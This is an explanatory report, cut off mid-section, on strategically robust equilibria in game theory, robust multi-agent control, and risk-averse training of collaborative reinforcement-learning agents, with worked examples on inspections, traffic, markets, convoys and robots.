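Lanzetti and colleagues prove that a strategically robust equilibrium exists for every ε in any game with finitely many players and actions, just as a Nash equilibrium does. A small change in the others' strategies changes the floor only slightly, and the floor of a mixture of two strategies is at least the weighted average of their floors. These two properties are enough for a fixed-point theorem to apply. The result extends to continuous actions, such as quantities or speeds, if the set of possible actions is closed and bounded and payoffs vary continuously.

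Finding such an equilibrium is also no harder, in the worst case, than finding a Nash equilibrium. The problem belongs to PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Computing an approximate Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in this class, even for two players, so finding such an equilibrium may still be hard.

The usual proof for Nash equilibria doesn't carry over. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no player can get a higher payoff by switching to a single action. But a player who maximises a guaranteed payoff may still do better by mixing actions, as in the two-action game where mixing raised the guarantee from 2 to 2.5. Lanzetti and colleagues instead use the dual form to build an ordinary game in which each player chooses both a strategy and a value for the dual variable λ, and rely on an earlier complexity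 result for games of that kind.

For two players, the equilibrium conditions form a linear complementarity problem. The unknowns come in pairs of non-negative numbers, and at least one number in each pair must be zero. The pairs have a direct meaning here:

- Either a player does not use an action, or the action is as useful as any other in the player's best strategy.
- Either the price λ is zero, or the adversary spends its whole budget ε.
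- Either the adversary does not make a particular substitution, or that substitution does enough damage to be worth its price.

Existing software solves problems of this form. With more than two players, the equations also contain products of different players' probabilities, which makes the problem harder.

### Inspections: when both sides are cautious

In the inspection game, a worker decides whether to work or shirk, and the employer, called the principal, decides whether to inspect. The worker's payoff is listed first.

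| | Principal inspects | Principal does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Worker shirks | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| Worker works | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, each player is indifferent between two actions. If the principal inspects with probability *y*, the worker gets 10(1 − *y*) from shirking and 5 from working, so *y* = 0.5. If the worker shirks with probability *x*, the principal gets −5*x* from inspecting and 5 − 15*x* from not inspecting, so *x* is also 0.5. The worker's expected payoff is 5 and the principal's is −2.5.

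If both players hedge, using total variation distance, the worker allows for inspections with probability up to *y* + ε, so the floor of shirking is 10(1 − *y* − ε). This equals 5 when *y* = 0.5 − ε. The principal allows for shirking with probability up to *x* + ε, and the two floors −5(*x* + ε) and 5 − 15(*x* + ε) are equal when *x* = 0.5 − ε. So in the robust equilibrium, the worker shirks with probability 0.5 − ε and the principal inspects with the same probability.

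At ε = 0.1, both probabilities are 0.4. The worker gets 0.6 × 5 from working and 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 from shirking without being caught, or 5.4 in total. The principal gets 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × (−1) = −1.4.

| ε | Probability of shirking, and of inspecting | Worker's payoff | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
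| above 0.5 | 0 for shirking, 1 for inspecting | 5 | 0 |

Both players gain from caution for every ε between 0 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the principal allows for so much shirking that always inspecting gives the highest worst-case payoff, although the worker never shirks. The principal's payoff then falls from nearly 5 to 0.

In this game, each player's caution benefits the other. If the worker shirks with probability 0.4 but the principal plays the Nash probability of 0.5, the worker still gets 5, while the principal's payoff rises to −1.5. If only the principal is cautious, the principal still gets −2.5 and the worker's payoff rises to 5.5.

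The gains therefore depend on both players wanting protection. A worker who is certain that the principal inspects only 40% of the time can get 6 by always shirking. This leaves the principal with −8, slightly worse than the −7.5 the Nash strategy would have given against the same worker. Always shirking is far outside the principal's admissible set, so the payoff floor does not apply.

### Routes, markets and charging cars

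Caution also helps in a version of Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road makes everybody's journey longer. Two drivers travel from S to T, either through A or through B. In the version on the slides of Lanzetti and colleagues, the roads from S to A and from B to T each take 5 minutes per car on them, and the roads from S to B and from A to T always take 9. (The slides give no unit of time, so minutes are only an illustration.)

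Without a link between A and B, each driver in the worst equilibrium chooses a route by a fair coin toss, and the average trip takes 16.5 minutes. A free bridge between A and B opens a shortcut over the two roads that get congested. In the worst Nash equilibrium with the bridge, each driver takes the shortcut 60% of the time and each original route 20% of the time, and the average rises to 18 minutes.

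If both drivers hedge at ε = 0.2, with all routes one unit apart, one equilibrium has them taking the shortcut 40% of the time and each original route 30% of the time. The average travel time falls to 17.3 minutes, and neither driver's expected time exceeds 18 minutes as long as the other stays within the set. Each driver allows for more traffic on the shortcut than predicted, so they are willing to use it only if its predicted traffic is lower than it would be without hedging.

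Lanzetti and colleagues likewise find in their computations that hedging shortens both drivers' journeys in the worst equilibrium. The paradox concerns only that equilibrium. With or without the bridge, the drivers could take different original routes and each arrive in 14 minutes, but caution does not ensure that they do so.

The same effect appears in markets, where it can raise firms' profits while their customers pay higher prices. Suppose two firms can produce a good at no cost and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. A firm that protects itself against ε extra units from its rival behaves as if its own cost per unit had risen by ε. If both firms do this, each produces (12 − ε)/3 units. At ε = 3, each produces 3 units, the price is 6, and each earns 18, as they would in a cartel that maximised their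 joint profit. At ε = 6, each earns 16 again, and at any higher ε they earn less than in the Nash equilibrium. Lanzetti and colleagues found higher profits for all firms in simulations with four firms in three markets, and describe this as more cooperative behaviour.

*Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to large populations in which each player's payoff depends on the others only through a total, such as the demand for electricity. The players hedge against errors in the predicted total instead of the behaviour of each individual, so the amount of computation does not grow with the number of players. The set of errors they hedge against can also allow for players who were not part of the original game.

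Feik and colleagues simulated 100 electric cars that each need 9 kWh overnight, with an electricity price that rises with demand. Without hedging, the cars charge mostly in the hours when other demand is low. Hedging makes them spread their charging more evenly, because a car that charges during a peak loses the most if demand turns out higher than predicted.

When the researchers added a surge in demand at a random time, a moderate ε lowered both the average and the worst cost. Too large an ε made the cars charge at nearly the same rate all night and stop exploiting the cheap hours. In a variant with a fixed evening price, ε = 1.2 reduced the total cost to the lowest possible level. Feik and colleagues leave open in which games hedging has this effect.

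### What the floor does not cover

The floor protects only one player's payoff. In the crossing game at ε = 0.5, slowing down is still the car's best strategy, even though the set of behaviours it guards against includes a family that crosses half the time and gets hit whenever it crosses. The family's injuries count only as far as the designer has included them in the car's payoffs. Driving rules that forbid a car from causing a collision do not depend on how the designer weighs those injuries.

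As in the stag hunt, the guarantee does not hold outside the set. At ε = 0.1, slowing down guarantees a payoff of 7.6 within the set, but it gives −2.2 if the family crosses 80% of the time.

Lanzetti and colleagues treat ε as a parameter to tune for each application. A city could estimate it by counting how often pedestrians step out in front of cars, but that rate may change in response to how the cars drive. If pedestrians come to expect a car to stop at least 45% of the time and otherwise slow down, crossing becomes at least as attractive to them as waiting. An ε based on the old counts would then be too small.

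Several equilibria can also remain. With ε between 0.022 and 0.1, the car may slow down because it predicts that the family will wait, while the family crosses because it predicts that the car will stop. They collide because each follows a different robust equilibrium. The family's choice to cross is at distance 1 from the car's prediction, so the car's guaranteed minimum payoff does not apply. In Nash's matching game, where players get 1 if their choices match and −10 if they don't, both ways of matching remain equilibria until ε reaches 0.5. Hedging then makes both players toss a coin, with an average payoff of −4.5.

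In two-player zero-sum games, the new equilibria are the same as the Nash equilibria for every ε. Each player's highest guaranteed payoff is at least the value of the game to that player, because an equilibrium strategy secures it, so both players must receive exactly that value. A small deviation by the opponent then can't lower a player's payoff, and neither can a large one, because payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities. The method therefore gives no extra protection to someone who already uses an equilibrium strategy in two-player poker.

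### Other ways to allow for mistakes and doubt

Trembling-hand perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975, is an earlier way of dealing with imperfect opponents. It keeps only the Nash equilibria that survive when players make mistakes with tiny probabilities. The keep-speed equilibrium passes this test, because keeping speed is the car's best action whenever the family crosses less than 2.2% of the time. Slowing down while the family waits is not a Nash equilibrium, so the test cannot select it.

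In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones. As they become less precise, their play moves from a Nash equilibrium towards choosing completely at random. If they chose completely at random, the car would keep its speed a third of the time and the family would cross half the time. The concept allows for players' errors, but it does not make players cautious about the errors of others. Researchers have since combined it with risk aversion. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combination gives a unique solution, which would avoid the problem of players aiming at different equilibria.

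Ganzfried's safe equilibrium is closer. It seems able to give some protection against behaviour outside the equilibrium, although Lanzetti and colleagues argue that it cannot. In the crossing game, a car that expects the family to wait with probability 1 − ε and to do its worst otherwise makes the same calculation as in the floor table, and slows down over the same range. The two sets of possible behaviour differ when the predicted strategy is mixed. Ganzfried's opponent then scales down all the predicted probabilities by the same factor, whereas the total variation set also lets the opponent take the whole ε from a single action.

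Economists had also studied players who distrust their own predictions. Dow and Werlang (1994), in *Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, let a player's probabilities add up to less than 1. If a driver assigns 0.85 to the pedestrian waiting and 0.05 to the pedestrian crossing, the missing 0.1 counts towards whichever outcome is worse for the driver, so keeping speed is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 50 = 1. Dow and Werlang prove that an equilibrium exists for any degree of aversion to uncertainty, and that players may choose security strategies even where ordinary theory cannot justify them.

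Marinacci (2000), in *Ambiguous games*, likewise allows vague beliefs about the opponents' strategies, and adds a term to the description of each game that controls how much this vagueness affects play. In both approaches, the doubt is part of a player's beliefs, which may come from past experience or custom. Instead of beliefs, Lanzetti and colleagues use the set of strategies within a given distance of those the others actually play in equilibrium. This makes it easier to see what a guarantee covers, but the centre of the set must be correct.

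Dow and Werlang's approach also changes the prediction for games played more than once. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If they play exactly twice, the standard argument starts from the second round, where both will betray. Neither can then gain later by cooperating in the first round, so they betray in both. Dow and Werlang show that this argument fails when players are uncertain about each other, because a player who cannot be sure what the other will do in the second round may have a reason to cooperate in the first.

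## Controllers that react to one another over time

The car and the family at the kerb each act once, but many machines adjust their inputs repeatedly while other machines do the same, as vehicles do in a convoy. One machine's small error can then grow, because each step starts from the state the previous step left.

Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, study systems in which several controllers steer one shared state, such as the gaps between vehicles. The next state depends linearly on the current state and all the controllers' inputs. Each controller has its own cost, which usually grows with the square of its effort and the square of the distance from a target. Because controllers minimise costs, a guarantee here is an upper limit on cost rather than a lower limit on payoff.

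### An equilibrium that only just works

In their motivating example, the state is a single number *x* that two controllers want to bring to zero:

next *x* = 1.05*x* + (input of controller 1) + (input of controller 2)

Without any input, *x* grows by 5% a step. Each controller is penalized for the square of its own inputs and for whatever remains of *x* at the end. A strategy here is a policy, a rule that chooses an input based on the states so far. In the Nash equilibrium, *x* shrinks by only about 2% a step for most of the run, because each controller leaves part of the work of reducing *x* to the other.

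The long-run solution of the example leaves little margin for deviation. Each controller removes about 3.3% of *x* per step. If controller 2 does half as much as controller 1 expects, *x* stops shrinking. If controller 2 does nothing, *x* grows by 1.7% a step and more than doubles in 50 steps.

### A charge for deviating

As in the crossing game, an imagined adversary chooses the others' inputs, but Velasevic and colleagues fix its deviation penalty in advance and set no limit on how far it may stray. In its usual form, the penalty is a number *m* times the squared difference between the adversary's inputs and the expected ones, added up over all steps. The robust cost of a policy is the worst result the adversary can achieve after paying:

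robust cost = max over the adversary's inputs *d* of [ cost under *d* − *m* × (squared deviation of *d*) ]

Strictly, this is a supremum, since the adversary may approach the worst result without reaching it. A profile is an equilibrium if no controller can lower its robust cost by changing only its own policy.

The guarantee follows in one line. Whatever inputs *w* the others really use, the adversary could have chosen *w* too, so the maximum is at least as large as the bracket for *w*. Therefore

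cost under *w* ≤ robust cost + *m* × (squared deviation of *w*)

The admissible set now contains everything the other agents can do, and the ceiling rises the further they deviate from their expected inputs. The expected inputs are those their policies would have produced in the states that actually occurred, so a partner that reacts as expected to an unexpected state has not deviated.

In a one-step example, the state is 1 away from its target, and two controllers each choose a correction. Each controller's cost is the square of its own correction plus the square of the remaining distance. In the Nash equilibrium, both correct by 1/3, and each has a cost of about 0.222. If both hedge with *m* = 2, both correct by 0.4, and each has a robust cost of 0.24. Each controller's actual cost is then at most 0.24 + 2 × (deviation)², where the deviation is the difference between the other controller's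 correction and 0.4.

| Partner's actual correction | Deviation from 0.4 | Actual cost | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| −0.6 (wrong direction) | 1 | 1.60 | 2.24 |

A hard limit of 0.2 on the partner's deviation, the kind of set used for the car and the pedestrians, would lead to the same corrections of 0.4. It would guarantee a cost of at most 0.32, but only if the deviation stayed within the limit. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, find the same relationship in problems with a single decision maker. They examine methods that keep cost below a target plus a fixed rate times the size of the prediction error. If costs are suitably convex, such a method has a solution that is also optimal for some hard limit. The two approaches can therefore recommend the same action with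 different guarantees.

Hard limits can still be used for systems that move over time. *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization* (Qin, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses them in simulations of up to eight aircraft planning routes around one another.

Each controller's designer chooses *m* and can set it separately for each partner, using a high value for a partner known to be reliable. A low *m* makes the ceiling start high but rise slowly as the deviation grows. In the one-step example with both corrections at 0.4, *m* = 1.2 gives a ceiling of 0.4 + 1.2 × (deviation)², and *m* = 11 gives about 0.204 + 11 × (deviation)².

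The penalty *m* must also be above a minimum. At *m* = 1 or below, each extra unit of deviation does the controller more harm than the penalty offsets, so the robust cost is infinite and there is no ceiling. Longer runs usually need a larger *m*, because an early deviation does damage at many later steps.

### What hedging does to the unstable system

Velasevic and colleagues find that when controller 1 hedges with *m* = 1.2 and controller 2 does not, *x* shrinks to about 46% of its value at each step, instead of 98%. Controller 2 could then push *x* the wrong way by half its value at every step without making *x* grow.

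Solving the equations shows that controller 1 removes about 0.59*x* per step. Controller 2 contributes almost nothing until the last few steps, because controller 1 is already reducing *x*. Over a long run, controller 1's cost is about thirteen times what it was in the Nash equilibrium, while controller 2's falls nearly to zero.

*Optimal Modified Feedback Strategies in LQ Games under Control Imperfections* (2025) describes a less anticipatory approach for two players, in which one player keeps its Nash policy and adds a correction for the deviations it observes in the other's inputs. The result is not an equilibrium, because the other player does not respond to the correction.

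### Between Nash control and H-infinity control

As *m* grows without limit, the penalty for any deviation outweighs what the adversary could gain from it. The adversary then plays exactly what the others are expected to play, and the equilibrium becomes a Nash equilibrium.

The opposite limit, where *m* approaches zero, leads to H-infinity control, a standard engineering method that treats outside influences as arbitrary disturbances. *Competitive Control* (2021) explains it as minimising the worst-case ratio of the controller's cost to the disturbance's energy, which is roughly its summed squares. To reach this limit, Velasevic and colleagues add a direct penalty, a number *s* times the squared size of the adversary's inputs, because otherwise nothing would restrain the adversary. The others' policies then no longer affect the problem, and the controller defends itself against any input,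 whatever the other agents want.

For values in between, the two penalties combine into one:

*s*·*d*² + *m*·(*d* − *u*)² = (*s* + *m*)·(*d* − *u*·*m*/(*s* + *m*))² + a term that does not depend on *d*

The adversary behaves as if it had to stay near a fraction *m*/(*s* + *m*) of the others' expected input *u*. With *s* = 1, this fraction is 90% at *m* = 9, 50% at *m* = 1 and 9% at *m* = 0.1. The controller therefore relies less on its partners' help as *m* falls.

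The direct penalty weakens the guarantee on the real cost because the upper bound also includes *s* times the squared size of the others' actual inputs. The bound therefore rises even when the others act exactly as expected. Pure H-infinity control treats a partner's help as a disturbance like any other.

### When the equilibrium is unique and computable

When the run has a fixed length and the controllers react to the state, an algorithm works backwards from the last step, solving one set of linear equations per step for all the controllers and their adversaries. Velasevic and colleagues prove that this produces exactly one equilibrium if, at every step, the penalties are strong enough to keep the adversaries' gains finite and the equations have a single solution. Each controller's input is then a multiple of the current state. The equilibrium is unique among those that remain equilibria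 from every state the system could reach.

If the controllers must commit to all their inputs in advance, the proof of a unique equilibrium requires each player's costs and penalties to curve steeply enough to outweigh the players' influence on one another through the penalties. This influence grows with *m*, because a more tightly constrained adversary follows every change in the others' plans. For two identical players in a simple case where all weights equal 1 and there is no direct penalty, the proof covers *m* between about 1.17 and 6.83. Below 1, the adversary is too strong. Above 6.83, a unique equilibrium may still exist, but this test cannot confirm it. With a direct penalty of *s* = 1, every *m* below 8 passes the test.

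Ordinary Nash equilibria are hardest to handle in games that have no end. According to *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (2019), such games may have several equilibria, and no general condition for uniqueness is known beyond systems with a single state variable. As the title indicates, controllers that learn by gradually improving their own policies may never reach an equilibrium.

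Velasevic and colleagues show that enough hedging removes this difficulty, provided that each controller could solve its own H-infinity problem. When *m* is small enough, there is exactly one equilibrium within a region of policies that can be made as large as desired. The controllers reach it by taking turns at best responses, each of which is a standard H-infinity design. These results hold because the deviation penalty is the only link between the controllers' calculations, and a small *m* weakens it. The theorem gives no threshold for *m*, and it applies where the controllers rely least on one another, so it may not help a designer who wants to keep most of the benefit of cooperation.

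### Hostile and faulty partners in simulation

The largest test of protection uses five nodes, one in the centre and four around it. Each node's state drifts towards the average of its neighbours' states, and each node has its own controller. All states start at 0, and each controller's objective is to bring its node's state to 5 after 20 steps with little effort. Velasevic and colleagues made only the centre robust, with *m* = 0.05. In the hostile scenarios, two outer nodes followed the policy of the centre's imagined adversary.

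| Centre's policy | Outer nodes | Centre's final state | Centre's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not robust | all behave as expected | 4.09 | 2.45 |
| Robust | all behave as expected | 4.76 | 4.51 |
| Not robust | two hostile | 2.22 | 19.70 |
| Robust | two hostile | 4.21 | 9.18 |

The robust policy lowers the centre's payoff by 2.06 when every node behaves as expected and raises it by 10.52 when two neighbours are hostile, so it improves the average payoff if such an attack happens in more than about one run in six. However, this attack favours the robust centre, whose policy is by construction the best reply to the same adversary when all four outer nodes play it. Velasevic and colleagues did not report how the centre fares against an attack it was not designed for.

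A second experiment used a fault instead of an attack. Two controllers had three steps to bring a state from 1 to 0, and a random constant error corrupted every input of controller 2. The error had a standard deviation of 2, which is large for a state that starts only 1 from its target. Controller 1 was either robust, with *m* = 0.1, or trusted its partner. The costs over 100,000 simulated runs were:

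| Controller 1 | 5th percentile of cost | 25th | Median | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.07 | 1.18 | 5.18 | 15.09 | 43.74 |
| Robust | 0.65 | 1.45 | 4.40 | 11.67 | 33.03 |

Robustness cuts the cost by 24% at the 95th percentile and 15% at the median, but raises it in the luckiest quarter of runs. *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026), an earlier and narrower study, found a similar 25% cut at the 95th percentile, with errors half as large and different penalties.

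In the same three-step task, controller 2 could also move its inputs towards the adversary's by a limited amount. The most cautious policies performed worst when there was no such movement and were among the best when it was large. A middle setting, with both penalties equal to 1, did fairly well in both cases.

### Convoys and competing firms

The other simulations show how hedging changes play when no agent deviates from its expected strategy. Each of four vehicles in a line commits in advance to how far it will move at each of 20 steps. The three followers aim to move 5 units a step and stay at least 20 units behind the vehicle ahead. When *m* is below about 154, the imagined adversary could do unlimited damage.

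When the vehicles start only 5 units apart, followers with *m* = 160 widen their gaps beyond 20, with the largest margins at the back of the line. With *m* = 1,000, which is close to the Nash equilibrium, the gaps approach 20 from below. When the vehicles start 20 apart, both settings give identical gaps. Any deviation would then raise the adversary's own cost by more than the harm it did, so even followers with *m* = 160 keep no extra margin. In this model a short gap only adds to a follower's cost, whereas the safe distance in the driving rules prevents a collision for any braking within the assumed limit.

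The last example has four firms that build up capacity over ten periods and then sell at a price of 30 minus their total capacity, the same kind of market in which hedging raised firms' profits in a single round. Each firm's return depended on the penalty:

| *m* | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return per firm | 46.31 | 50.55 | 52.97 | 48.48 |

As in the single round, caution raises returns only up to a point. With these numbers, firms that did not hedge would earn about 34.6 each, and a cartel that maximised joint profit would earn about 53.0 each. At *m* = 2, caution alone raises the firms' returns almost exactly to the cartel level. In a second version, the firms compete for shares of a fixed prize, and returns rise steadily from 3.69 at *m* = 0.4 to 5.46 at *m* = 0.05.

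Controllers with a common target can also gain from hedging. In the one-step example, hedging with *m* = 2 lowered each controller's cost from 0.222 to 0.200, the lowest that equal sharing allows, because each did more in case the other did less. At *m* = 1.1, both did too much, and each controller's cost was 0.231. Velasevic and colleagues likewise found that the total cost fell over part of the range of *m* in both the three-step task and the five-node network.

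### Known models and simulated partners

All this evidence comes from simulations in which every controller knows exactly how the system responds, and those that react to the state observe it without error or delay. The ceiling on cost depends on that knowledge and covers only errors that act like a change in the others' inputs. If *x* in the two-controller example really grew by 10% a step instead of 5%, this would have the same effect as an error of 0.05*x* in controller 2's input, so the ceiling would still apply. In the five-node network, the imagined adversary acts only through the outer nodes, so the guarantee doesn't cover a mistake about the centre's own motor or a faulty sensor at the centre, which would make the centre depart from its own policy.

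To compute an equilibrium, a controller also needs to know the others' costs and how cautious they are. If it has these wrong, the ceiling still holds, but its prediction is wrong and it treats the others' ordinary behaviour as deviation. Velasevic and colleagues do not test this with controllers from different designers, with people, or on physical machines, and they do not estimate *m* from data. To estimate it, a designer would need records of how far real partners stray, and the partners' behaviour could change once they noticed that a cautious controller was making most of the effort.

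## AI teammates that must work with unfamiliar partners

The controllers in the convoy and the two-controller example compute their policies from a known model of the system. Many AI agents have no such model and instead learn by trial and error, repeating a task many thousands of times in simulation alongside other learning agents. This approach is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. Agents that learn together often do well as a team but fail with other partners.

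Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, give two reasons why agents trained together can fail with unfamiliar partners. First, partners develop private conventions. If two kitchen robots always circle the table clockwise, a newcomer that circles the other way will bump into them. Second, agents may free-ride. When each agent is penalized for its own effort but the team shares the reward, one may learn to do all the work while its partner stands still. The pair succeeds as long as it stays together, but if two of the idle agents are paired, neither will cook.

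Neither problem shows up in a team's score during training. Cross-play, which tests an agent with partners it did not train with, reveals both.

### A price on the partner's deviations

Suppose an agent plays strategy *x* and expects its partner to play a known strategy. Qu and colleagues replace the agent's expected payoff with a more cautious value:

cautious payoff = inf over *p* of [ U(*x*, *p*) + KL(*p*, partner)/τ ]

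An imagined adversary takes the partner's place and plays *p*. The infimum (inf) is the lowest value the adversary can reach or approach. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the adversary's strategy and the expected one. The factor 1/τ is a deviation penalty like the one the controllers used, so a larger τ penalizes deviations less and makes the agent more cautious.

This attitude is called strategic risk aversion because the agent guards only against uncertainty about what the others will do. The idea comes from Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*. They deliberately leave out the agent's own randomness, since an equilibrium may not exist if players also dislike the uncertainty they create themselves.

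The agent does not have to search over every *p*. The adversary's best choice is to multiply the expected probability of each partner action by exp(−τ*u*), where *u* is the agent's payoff if the partner takes that action, and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Actions that hurt the agent therefore become more likely. Substituting this choice into the definition gives

cautious payoff = −(1/τ) · log E[exp(−τ*u*)]

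where E is the average over the partner's expected actions and log is the natural logarithm.

A small game from Qu and colleagues shows the risk of relying on a partner. Two players each decide whether to contribute. Both receive 1 if at least one of them contributes and 0 otherwise, and each contributor loses 0.4. An agent that contributes therefore gets 0.6 whatever its partner does, while one that doesn't gets 1 or 0, depending on the partner. If the partner is expected to contribute with probability 0.9, not contributing has the higher expected payoff, 0.9, but the agent gets 0 if the partner doesn't contribute.

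| τ | Value of not contributing | Value of contributing | Probability that the imagined partner contributes if the agent does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no caution) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 3.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Free-riding looks better until τ reaches about 3.4. Beyond that, the agent prefers to do the work itself.

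As with the controllers, the penalty guarantees a minimum expected payoff. If the partner plays *q*, that minimum is the cautious payoff minus KL(*q*, partner)/τ. At τ = 5, a free-rider whose partner contributes only half the time is guaranteed at least 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, and actually gets 0.5.

How much caution a given τ produces depends on the size of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on caution as multiplying τ by ten. Qu and colleagues used values of τ from 0.01 in a card game to 20 in a simulated warehouse, and these values cannot be compared directly.

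### Why the agents must act a little at random

The Kullback-Leibler penalty is infinite for any action that the partner is expected never to take, which is also why it was unsuitable for the car at the crossing. If the partner in the contribution game is expected to contribute with certainty, not contributing is worth exactly 1 at every τ, so the agent has no protection against a partner who deviates. If the expected probability of contributing is 0.99, not contributing is worth 0.82 at τ = 5.

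Qu and colleagues avoid the problem by rewarding every agent for randomness. They add η times the entropy of the agent's strategy to its payoff, where entropy measures how evenly the strategy spreads its probability. (They call the weight η ε, which this report uses for the robustness level.) In equilibrium, every action has a probability of at least exp(−*v*/η)/*n*, where *n* is the number of actions and *v* is the spread between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. The adversary's penalty for using any action is therefore finite, and no partner behaviour falls outside the set.

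For the contribution game with η = 0.2, this minimum is about 1 in 2,200. The adversary incurs a large penalty for using a very rare action, so protection against that action is weak unless τ is large. The randomness also lowers payoffs, because agents sometimes take actions they know to be worse.

### Equilibria with and without free-riding

In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, each player's strategy maximises its risk-adjusted payoff plus a reward for randomness. The equilibrium becomes a Nash equilibrium when the degree of risk aversion, τ, and the weight on randomness, η, both shrink to zero. When τ grows without limit and η shrinks to zero, each player uses a security strategy, which maximises its worst-case payoff.

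Mazumdar and colleagues proposed this equilibrium partly because it can be easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. With suitable amounts of caution and randomness, players can reach it in polynomial time by ordinary learning rules, and these amounts do not depend on the game's payoffs. They also found that amounts within this range reproduce people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1%. Because they fitted the amounts to each game, this shows that the model can describe human play but not that it can predict it. For two-player games with no fixed end, in which later payoffs count for less, *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) gives a learning algorithm that provably converges to such an equilibrium.

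At η = 0.2, the contribution game has three equilibria if the players are not cautious. In one, both contribute with the same probability. In the other two, one player contributes about 88% of the time and the other about 20%. Solving the equilibrium conditions shows that as τ increases, the unequal equilibria move closer together and disappear at τ ≈ 0.83. At τ = 10, both players contribute about 79% of the time.

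The table compares these agents, leaving out the reward for randomness. The strangers in the third column trained with the same amount of caution. For the agents without caution, a stranger is equally likely to be a contributor or a free-rider.

| Agent | Payoff with its training partner | Average payoff with a stranger | Payoff with a partner who never contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor, no caution | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
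| Free-rider, no caution | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Cautious agent, τ = 10 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Without caution, agents average a payoff of 0.69 with familiar partners and 0.57 with strangers. Cautious agents average 0.64 with either. Caution lowers the average with familiar partners because this game needs only one contributor, and two cautious agents often both contribute, so the second contribution is wasted.

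Qu and colleagues prove a general result about free-riding, which they measure as the difference δ between the two players' expected costs. It covers two-player games with finitely many actions in which the shared reward does not depend on who does what and both players have the same costs. No equilibrium has a difference greater than δ if

τ > 2(η·log *n* + *v*)(highest cost − lowest cost)² / (η²δ²)

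In the proof, every action has a minimum probability that is not near zero, so the penalty is at most a fixed number divided by τ. When τ is large, the penalty hardly matters, and both players maximise almost the same objective, which is their payoff against the worst possible partner plus the reward for randomness. That objective has a single best strategy, so both players must be close to it and their costs must be nearly equal.

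The threshold is very conservative. Without caution, the unequal equilibria in the contribution game have a cost difference of 0.275. The theorem rules out a larger difference only when τ exceeds about 160, although the unequal equilibria have already disappeared at τ = 0.83.

Equal effort can also mean that both players do little. Suppose the reward of 1 requires both players to contribute, and the partner is again expected to do so 90% of the time. Without caution, contributing is worth 0.5, compared with 0 for not contributing. Once τ passes about 5.7, the agent stops contributing because the cautious value of doing so falls below 0. Caution encourages effort when one agent's work can replace the other's, but discourages it when the job needs both, as in the stag hunt.

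### When caution raises everyone's payoff

In a second theorem, Qu and colleagues show that caution can increase the shared reward. Each agent chooses a quantity, such as a force, and the reward is a quadratic function of the total that rises to a peak and then falls. Each agent also incurs a penalty proportional to the square of its own quantity. Within the range of τ for which the cautious payoffs stay finite, the expected shared reward rises with τ. This reward excludes the penalties, so the theorem does not imply that the agents end up better off.

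Qu and colleagues' example of two robots pushing an object shows the difference. It is the controllers' one-step example with all costs halved. The object should move a distance of 1, and it moves by the sum of the two forces. In equilibrium, each robot's force averages 1/(3 − τη/2), with some random variation.

| τη | Average force per robot | Average total | Payoff per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
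| 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | −0.111 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.800 | −0.100 |
| 1.71 | 0.467 | 0.933 | −0.111 |
| just under 2 | 0.500 | 1.000 | −0.125 |

The payoffs leave out a loss of 0.75η that comes from the random variation and does not depend on τ.

As with the controllers, each cautious robot pushes harder in case the other pushes less. This helps both until they push with a force of 0.4, because each gains more from the other's extra force than it loses by adding its own. When τη passes 1.71, both are worse off than without caution, although the object is closer to the target. At τη = 2, the adversary can do unlimited damage and the calculation breaks down.

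Both robots have to be cautious for this to work. If only one has τη = 1, it pushes with 0.5 and its partner reduces its push to 0.25. The cautious robot's payoff falls from −0.111 to −0.156, while its partner's rises to −0.063. A developer who makes only its own robots cautious may therefore lower their payoffs and raise those of other developers' robots.

The table also shows that caution affects how hard the robots push only when there is a reward for randomness. The formula includes τ only in the product τη, so τ would have no effect if η were zero.

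### Training against an adversary

In larger tasks, agents are neural networks and nobody can write down the equilibrium. Qu and colleagues start from independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a standard method in which each agent plays, estimates which of its actions did better than usual, and makes them slightly more likely. Their version, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), gives every learning agent an adversary, which is a second neural network. Each round of training has three steps:

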